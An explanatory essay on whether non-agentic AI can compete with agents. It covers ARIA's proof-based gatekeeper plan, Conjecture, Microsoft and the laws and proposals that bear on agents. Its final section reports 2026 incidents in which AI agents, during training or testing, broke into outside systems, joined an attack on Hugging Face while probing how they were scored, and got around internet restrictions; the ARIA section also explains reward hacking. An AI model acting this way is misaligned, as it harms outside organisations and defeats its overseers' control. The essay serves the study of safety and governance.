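Most of the money goes to whoever controls the part that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Governments fund ECMWF's work, and it makes many of its forecasts openly available. If an energy company pays an agent's provider $2 to analyse a free forecast, ECMWF receives none of it, even though the analysis would be useless if the forecast were wrong.

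Companies profited from public forecasts before agents existed, and they still do. The weather company Meteomatics sells access to AIFS ENS with finer geographical detail and promotes it to energy traders (Narindal-Aoki, 2025, *ECMWF’s AIFS-ENS Model Now Available via Meteomatics API and MetX*). An agent provider that charges for handling a public forecast is in much the same business.

Alphabet has kept more of the value with each new protein model. Buntz points out that Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 openly and restricted access to the code for AlphaFold 3, while IsoDDE is entirely private. Drug companies pay to work with Isomorphic. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and could pay up to $1.7 billion more, according to The Pharma Letter. Isomorphic owns both the predictors and the agents, so it doesn't have to share this income with an outside agent company.

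That position depends on IsoDDE staying ahead of open models. Several of these, including Boltz-2 and Chai-1, now roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of how drugs fit proteins. An agent company can use such models without paying Alphabet, and general-purpose AI companies are already looking for the same customers. The Daily Upside's *AI Drug Designer Isomorphic Details Lofty Plans for $2.1B in New Funding* reports that Novo Nordisk and Sanofi have worked with OpenAI. If open models caught up with IsoDDE too, prediction alone would earn little, and drug companies would choose suppliers by the quality of their agents, laboratories or private data.

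### Does the agent or the predictor deserve the credit?

When an agent uses a protein model to design a promising molecule, people may credit the agent for work the protein model did. Barak's forklift comparison applies here, because the agent decides what to lift and the protein model provides the strength.

The results of an agent's search can depend heavily on the accuracy of its predictor. Suppose an agent considers a million molecules, of which 100 would bind well to the target. Its predictor correctly accepts 80 of those but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 molecules. Fewer than one in 100 of the accepted molecules binds well. If a better predictor accepts the same 80 but only 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000, roughly one in 14 binds well.

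| Search | Molecules accepted | Good ones among them | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million molecules, original predictor | About 10,080 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Ten million molecules, original predictor | About 100,800 | 800 | 0.8% |
| One million molecules, better predictor | About 1,080 | 80 | 7.4% |

An agent that uses the original predictor to search ten times as many molecules finds more good ones, but the laboratory still has to test the same number of molecules for each success. The better predictor cuts that number by about 90%. A simple script could run any of these searches, so none of the improvement in the last row comes from agency.

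An agent can make its own contribution if it uses laboratory results to decide what to try next. After 50 similar failures, for instance, it might treat the predictor as unreliable for that family of molecules and try others. A good chemist would do the same, perhaps more slowly. To measure the agent's contribution, a company would have to compare an agent, a fixed script and a team of chemists, each given the same predictor and number of laboratory tests. Isomorphic has published accuracy figures for its predictors but no such comparison, so its results so far are evidence of better prediction but provide very little evidence about the value of its agents.

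## What became of the other safety-motivated projects?

The builders of protein and weather models gave up very little by leaving out agency. Three other organisations limited what AI could do on its own because they thought unrestricted autonomy was dangerous: the British research agency ARIA, the London start-up Conjecture, and Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division led by Mustafa Suleyman. ARIA abandoned central parts of its plan before testing them, Conjecture left little evidence of what it achieved, and Microsoft announced limits on its future AI while selling agents.

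### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. Developers usually check a model by asking it many questions or having skilled testers try to make it misbehave. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) objected that both methods cover only the situations somebody thinks to try. He wanted proof, before anyone switched a system on, that its chance of causing harm would stay below a limit in every situation it could plausibly meet.

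He called the safeguard a gatekeeper. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves, and a specification of acceptable outcomes. A verifier checks a proof that a proposed policy, the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, satisfies the specification within the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a 10-metre water tank. According to the world model, pumping raises the level by at most half a metre a minute. The policy checks the level every minute and doesn't pump if it is 9 metres or more. If the tank starts below 9 metres, the level can never go above 9.5, because each minute of pumping starts below 9 and adds at most half a metre. This argument covers every possible sequence of events, not just those that come up in a simulation.

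Proofs about a real electricity grid would be far too long for people to write, so Dalrymple wanted AI to find them. This is less risky than it sounds, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Discovering that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms it. In the same way, a small, trusted program can check a proof from an untrusted AI system.

Dalrymple's example of a specification sets a limit on new harm:

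P(someone comes to harm with the AI, but would not have if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

LawZero's guardrail also compares an action with doing nothing, but it limits the relative increase in risk. This rule limits the probability itself and can be very strict. Suppose power cuts injure someone on 1% of days without the AI system and on 0.1% of days with it, but the remaining injuries fall on days that would otherwise have been safe. The system prevents ten injuries for every one it causes, but if the limit applies to each day, it still fails because 0.1% is ten times the limit.

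A proof is also only as reliable as its world model. If the model of the water tank leaves out rain, the proof passes every check and the tank can still overflow. Dalrymple wanted teams to audit the models, and he looked for early applications that scientists already understood well and that were difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. Electricity grids and supply chains fit that description much better than most of the work people give to general-purpose agents.

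He also considered checking actions one at a time. Before each action, the verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still make things safe afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this quickly enough, the backup takes over.

Safeguarded AI could have produced some tools that only advise people, but much of its plan concerned autonomous systems with proven limits. It therefore aimed to restrict agents, which is less radical than LawZero's original aim of doing without them.

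One of Dalrymple's three technical areas was meant to challenge the claim that nobody would use provably safe systems because "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". He suggested that the main players might agree to use superhuman AI only behind such safeguards if the risky period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. The 5% threshold is low, but it assumes that everyone has agreed to hold back. Without an agreement, a company earning 5% of what its rivals earn would soon be in trouble, so the plan depended heavily on international cooperation.

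### What the £59 million paid for

ARIA gave the programme £59 million. The work began with theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects, mostly at British universities, to develop mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Seven have closed, though such projects normally end when their contracts do. ARIA set aside another £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

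Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, studied how medicines get from factories to patients. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply chains and began working with companies to test the results. This was useful preparation, but still far from having an AI system run a supply chain within a proven limit.

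ARIA also planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single non-profit, which would have adapted leading AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train policies that a verifier could check. According to ARIA, up to five teams received funding to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

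### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills he had planned to fund, and he saw little point in spending two years on a specialised proof-finder if a better one would be on sale first.

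Dalrymple had also told colleagues that ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants. He attributed this to the falling value of having a dedicated team, rather than to weak proposals. ARIA moved the £18 million into the programme's software tools, so a shortage of money wasn't the reason.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications such as grids and supply chains. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI that would be much safer than an open chat service. This made sense only if developers might hold back their most dangerous models. ARIA says that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.)

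Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient to advanced AI, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA has cancelled the larger phase that was supposed to follow the original nine application projects. Those nine will run to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. The cancellation doesn't mean that the technique failed. ARIA never compared a gatekept system with an ordinary agent on a working grid, so it is still unclear whether the restricted system would have been good enough for customers to choose.

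The change does support the prediction that voluntary restraint won't last. Dalrymple's plan needed developers to hold back dangerous models long enough for a safer alternative to be built, and by ARIA's own account they didn't. The pace of progress also made a two-year research contract look obsolete before it began. LawZero faces the same difficulty with its predictor and responded similarly, by turning to shorter-term goals.

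### From restraining agents to employing them

ARIA now wants fleets of AI agents to write software and prove that it is correct. Such proofs have always been extremely laborious. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines.

AI could make this much cheaper. The same document cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in three programming languages designed for such proofs. Given only the specification, existing language models could produce a program with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The spread suggests that success depends a lot on the language and the choice of tasks. Short programs are also much easier to verify than a whole operating system.

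Proofs could also reduce reward hacking. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and three test lists are the only check. It could pass by storing the three correct answers. A proof has to cover every possible list, so this trick wouldn't work. But if the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and conditions like that are easy to forget for a large program.

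ARIA addresses incomplete specifications by having people attack the software. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and proving a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA originally offered £20 million and has since announced eight projects worth £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code used on millions of Android devices. A project that started on 1 September 2026, the first available date, would have time for about eight cycles before the funding ends in November 2027.

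The containment work still limits what agents can do, but the wider programme could give them more autonomy, because ARIA hopes that proofs will make AI safe to use where people now have to oversee it. In the earlier example of a 40-step task, human approval added 40 minutes. If a proof-checker could replace the reviewer and took one second per step, the delay would fall to 40 seconds. Agents would then keep most of their speed advantage over tools and lose much of their safety disadvantage. That could be very good for safety, but it would make it harder for tools to compete.

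### Conjecture's human-like reasoning

Conjecture tried to limit how AI systems reason rather than prove limits on what they do. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a community that built some of the first large language models anyone could download. Conjecture had grown to 20 people by its second anniversary, according to Leahy's *2 Years* (2024).

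Conjecture's central idea, Cognitive Emulation, was to build AI that reaches its conclusions through steps a person could follow. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, an entry in an AI safety guide, says such a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A conventional chess program can examine millions of positions for a single move, too many for anyone to follow. A cognitive emulation would weigh a few plans, roughly as a grandmaster does, and its owner could question each one.

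It would presumably also lose to the conventional program. Conjecture accepted such limits because it wanted to keep AI within bounds that people could understand and control. But the history of computer chess, which Gwern used as evidence against human involvement, isn't encouraging for a business that sells human-like reasoning, because customers would have to value understanding an answer more than getting a better one.

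Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposes building systems from separate components and using language models sparingly, so that the systems' reasoning is easy to follow. It contrasts this with the "default" path, in which developers make one model as general and powerful as possible and then build agents on top of it.

An insurer, for example, could use a language model to read the date and amount on a claim, and ordinary code to compare them with the customer's policy. If the payment were wrong, staff could see whether the model had misread the form or the code had applied the wrong rule. The model's reading would still be opaque, but it would be a small, checkable part of the process. But somebody has to work out the steps in advance, so if a claim arrived as a voicemail, this system would stop, whereas an agent might transcribe it and carry on.

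*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) set out the company's plans for 2025 and beyond. Leahy and Alfour expected AI on its current path to become capable of replacing all of humanity, and thought people were unlikely to survive that. Their alternative was "cognitive software", which would apply the discipline of ordinary software development to AI.

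The product behind this plan was Tactics, a system for programming with language models. In *Tactics*, Conjecture promotes it as more reliable than plain language models or agent frameworks and promises that users can review every step. Conjecture published two tutorials for it that December, one for a copy of the web game Infinite Craft and the other for a simple text-based game. In April 2025, these were still the newest articles Conjecture listed.

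The tutorials show that people could build small programs with Tactics, but not that a company could run its claims department on it or that it would make fewer mistakes than an agent. There seem to be no public figures for its users or revenue, and no published comparison with an agent on the same work. Conjecture has advertised for new partners for Tactics, which could mean that it lacked customers or money, but growing companies look for partners too.

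There is too little public information to say why Conjecture didn't become a visible competitor to the agent companies, or what state the business is in now. Cognitive Emulation may not have worked, or it may have worked and found no buyers. A company of 20 people may have been too small to find out whether it would work or sell. Conjecture's obscurity fits the prediction that agents will win, but most small software companies remain obscure whatever they build.

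### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft had far more money than ARIA or Conjecture. In November 2025 Suleyman published an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, and announced a team to pursue the idea. He wanted AI that would far exceed human ability on particular problems, mostly within a single field, and he rejected the goal of an unlimited, highly autonomous system. His examples included medical diagnosis, clean energy and a personal AI companion, though the companion is hard to describe as specific to one field.

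Limiting an AI system to one field doesn't necessarily limit its autonomy. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved about 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, compared with about 20% for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. It worked with simulated patients, choosing step by step which questions to ask and which tests to order. It was therefore fairly agentic in gathering evidence, even though its final output was only a diagnosis.

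Microsoft has since released more tools and also expanded its agent business. In April 2026 Microsoft AI released models that transcribe speech, imitate voices and generate images. Microsoft introduced Agent 365, a system for managing large numbers of agents, in the same month as Suleyman's essay. In March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, which uses Anthropic's technology to carry out long tasks across a customer's email, calendar and files. The user can check or approve the work at certain points.

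These agents don't strictly contradict the essay, which was about future systems much more capable than an office assistant. But the essay doesn't say how much autonomy would be too much, or which actions would always need a person's approval, so it is hard to say which products would break its promise. Microsoft also hasn't had to give up any sales to keep that promise. The commitment would be tested if Microsoft built a more capable general agent and had to decide whether to withhold it while rivals sold similar ones.

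## Have governments favoured non-agentic designs?

A company that gives up agents while its rivals keep them risks losing customers. Governments could reduce that risk by funding other designs, buying them for public offices or placing heavier legal duties on agents. By December 2026 they had made one large research commitment to a non-agentic design and had occasionally praised it, but they had done very little to help it through purchasing or legislation.

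### Research money and praise

The main government research funding for non-agentic AI is the up to C$300 million that Canada and Germany committed to LawZero. ARIA's £59 million went towards restraining agents, and part of it now funds agents that write verified software. Governments also fund weather models such as AIFS, but they do so for the forecasts and had no agentic alternative to reject.

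The United States government spends little even on testing AI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Commerce Department division that assesses new models gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The full commitment to LawZero, about US$216 million, would fund the division at that level for more than 21 years. The division also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Buyers therefore can't expect it to provide new public evidence on how much riskier agents are than tools, though this doesn't show that the government prefers agents.

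The clearest endorsement by a minister so far is Wildberger's remark contrasting LawZero's design with uncontrollable agents. But the announcement didn't commit either government to using Scientist AI in its own offices or to restricting the agents he warned about.

### What public offices buy

Evidence from the United States suggests that public offices are moving away from using AI only as a tool. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff and budget cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. A rule limiting public offices to AI tools would give the makers of those tools some dependable customers.

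Budget cuts can push people out of the process, as Gwern expected competition to do, even in an office that has no competitors. Suppose ten officials each check 60 AI-drafted decisions a day, for a total of 600. If cuts leave six officials, they can check only 360, and the office must either delay the other 240 each day or send them out unchecked.

Cost could also push some offices back towards non-agentic tools. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months. Agencies have relied on free trials and discounts, and many will soon pay the full price per token. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so the change should affect them most. Thomas suggested resetting agents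 that lose track of what their tasks require and said agencies could build their own agentic systems, but he didn't recommend giving up agents.

At the same event Justin Herman of Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, recommended fixed-price contracts tied to outcomes. Such contracts would suit agents well because their sellers can promise a finished job, while the seller of a tool that supplies information can't promise that anyone will act on it. None of these speakers treated a system's lack of agency as worth paying for, though a few remarks don't show how much government agencies spend on either kind of system.

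### What brings a developer under the law?

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that people use the term inconsistently and that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had taken a similar position in April, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

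The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. *Article 51* presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and lets the European Commission designate other models that are equally capable or influential. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes computing power as an approximation of capability. It also lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the grounds for designation, along with others such as its number of users and the quality of its training data.

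The threshold does not depend on whether a system acts. By the rule of six calculations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. A company could then put the model in an agent scaffold without adding to the total. Training a predictor with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations and exceed the threshold, even if the predictor only answered questions.

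The rule could disadvantage LawZero's safety method. The total includes computing used to generate synthetic data, which would probably cover contextualisation, LawZero's conversion of its training text. If the converting model were as large as the predictor, the extra 67% would bring a 70-billion-parameter predictor to about 1.05 × 10²⁵ calculations, enough to fall under the stricter rules. Reinforcement learning for an agent of the same size would also count, but it could add more than 50% to the original total before the agent fell under those rules.

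A voluntary code that helps companies comply with the Act comes closer to favouring non-agentic designs. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which Bengio helped to draft as chair of a working group, requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It lists autonomous operation, tool use, long-term planning and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of these risks. The developer of an agent therefore has more to examine, and probably more to fix, than the developer of an oracle with the same knowledge.

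A capable predictor would still raise considerable concerns under the code. The code lists forecasting alongside planning as a source of risk, and an oracle that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it takes no action. The code also relaxes some testing requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one a company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This favours weak models more than non-agentic ones, because a predictor that knew considerably more than the earlier model could fail to qualify even if it had little ability to act.

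Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI rules by demanding documents, examining models, requiring changes and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) links the rules to recent public concern about AI acting outside human control. But the rules require developers to manage that risk, which they can do by supervising agents better.

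The Act also places duties on systems whose purpose makes them "high-risk", such as those that screen job applicants. These duties include human oversight, but an agent can meet that requirement if a competent person can monitor and stop it. Most of the duties don't begin until December 2027 or August 2028.

California's law bases its requirements on computing power and revenue instead. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including any reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

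The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An agent is far more likely than an oracle to do the last two. These risks determine what a large developer has to assess, but they don't affect which developers the law covers.

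New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same computing threshold, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

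| Law | Position in December 2026 | What triggers the main duties | Where agency matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Commission enforcing since August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, or designation | Autonomy and tools can support a designation and add risks to manage |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties begin in 2027 and 2028 | Intended use | A person must be able to oversee the system |
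| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ training calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Unsupervised crimes and evading control count as catastrophic risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same computing and revenue thresholds as California | No separate threshold for agents |

LawZero is exempt from the heavier American duties because its revenue is too low, but a start-up selling agents with similarly low revenue would be exempt too. If the start-up built its agents on another company's model without further training, it wouldn't count as a frontier developer at all.

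### Proposals to restrict agents

Anthony Aguirre wants the law to steer developers towards tools. He is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's funders. In *Keep The Future Human* he argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of the three, and he calls these Tool AI. His definition is broader than usual because it includes self-driving cars and other narrow agents as well as powerful oracles.

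Aguirre's plan would first require developers to measure and report the computing power they use. It would then ban them from using more than 10²⁷ calculations, 100 times the European threshold, to train a model and run it to produce any output. It would also limit a running system to 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly what 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips can supply. Developers can exceed the European and American thresholds if they accept extra duties, but they could not legally exceed Aguirre's limits. Regulators would also license models below the limits, with stricter safety requirements for more capable ones.

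Of Aguirre's proposals, the one on liability would help tools most directly. Victims normally have to prove that a company was negligent. Aguirre would remove this requirement for systems that combine all three properties, and would let victims claim from any company that helped build the system. Developers could return to the ordinary rule by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe enough.

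Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. If its developer were strictly liable, meaning it had to pay regardless of fault, its expected cost would be $10 million a year. Under the ordinary negligence rule, if victims could prove fault only one time in ten, the expected cost would be $1 million. The $9 million difference would mean little to Anthropic. If the annual risk were one in 20, the difference would be $450 million, which could change what a company decided to build. Strict liability therefore favours tools over agents only if agents are quite dangerous and companies believe it. It also deters less when the damage is more than a company could pay. Aguirre worries that lawsuits would take years and end in fines too small to matter to large companies, so he would make executives personally liable in some cases. He would also let judges halt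 dangerous work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argued for a narrower restriction in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They divided systems into five levels according to how much the model controls. At the first level, a program displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer has written. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

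They then considered how each level affects values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. For example, an agent given access to a bank account to shop for its owner could also empty the account. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify such risks. But they supported semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, so a government that fully followed their advice would still leave most agents on the market.

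Bengio's call to regulate the computing power used for training doesn't distinguish agents from predictors either. Such regulation would restrain the agent companies first because they are closest to any likely limit. LawZero might be able to rent 1,000 chips, which would need about 79 years to reach Aguirre's limit at 400 trillion useful calculations a second per chip. But a strict limit could eventually stop LawZero too if it tried to build a full agent.

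### Cost, definition and enforcement

Under restrictions, society would lose whatever agents can do that tools can't. Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy expect advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change and hunger and to bring large economic gains. Aguirre concedes that medical progress would be slower without AGI. He replies that researchers with good tools could still achieve most of what people want, and that humanity can build AGI later if it becomes safe, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. His second point is strong if the chance of catastrophe is substantial, but his first assumes that tools are nearly as useful as agents, which Gwern denies. If Gwern is right, society would lose more from restrictions, and companies would have more reason to evade them.

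Legislators would also have to define what they were restricting. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban using that definition could cover almost nothing, because a company could escape it by running its agent in a restricted environment, even a badly secured one. Removing "beyond predefined constraints" would close that loophole, but the ban would then cover coding agents such as Claude Code, the industry's most successful product.

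Aguirre accepts that AGI has no sharp boundary. He proposes using computing limits where the law needs a clear line, and elsewhere making developers prove that their systems are passive. Putting the burden of proof on developers is sensible because they know their systems best. But he also acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. A customer could buy a passive model and put it in a loop the same day. Aguirre's rule that victims can claim from everyone involved helps, since the developer might still have to pay.

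Enforcement is easiest at the chip level because only a few companies make advanced chips. Aguirre proposes built-in controls that would let a chip work only in an approved place, or only for a set number of calculations before its owner needed new permission. Inspectors wouldn't have to read anyone's code. But they couldn't detect a small agent running on ordinary computers, and a fixed limit on calculations would become less effective as methods improved. He cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If general models improved at that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ calculations today would need only 10²⁶ in about two and a half years.

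The limits would also need support from at least the United States and China, because companies could otherwise move their work abroad. The Associated Press describes President Trump's approach to AI safety as outwardly hands-off, so American support looks unlikely for now.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, incidents involving AI companies' own agents gave governments an obvious reason to act. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) describes agents that, during training or evaluation, entered outside systems, including a reporting service for Australian Medicare statistics, and altered another organisation's database. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and concludes that they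 were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face, the best-known victim of such agents, employed the researchers who had argued against fully autonomous agents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

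Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. After an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September, the company said it was pausing training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

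OpenAI's September pause makes a legal distinction between answering and acting look more practical than critics suggest. To reduce the danger quickly, the company singled out its models' ability to use tools, so it evidently thought it could separate that ability from the rest well enough to switch it off. But OpenAI presented the restriction as temporary, to last until it had better safeguards, and announced no move to non-agentic products.

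The broader response from the industry and the White House also focused on making agents safer. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate their pace and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators in, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). A slower pace would give LawZero time to catch up, but outside evaluators could make customers more willing to trust agents.

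Later that month Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and a company could satisfy all three provisions without limiting the autonomy of the agents it sells. The European Commission has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents, which also presupposes that people will keep using them.

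Buyers don't seem to have been put off. Use of OpenAI's Codex began to rise sharply only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing. The agents had escaped during training and testing, not while working for customers, so a firm using Codex to fix its website had no direct evidence that the product would attack anyone.

Canada and Germany made their commitment to LawZero in September, two months after the attack. Both governments had already shown interest in February, so the incidents can't have started the process, though they may have hurried the decision or increased the sum. The incidents more clearly affected LawZero itself, which turned to shorter-term goals partly because of the attack.
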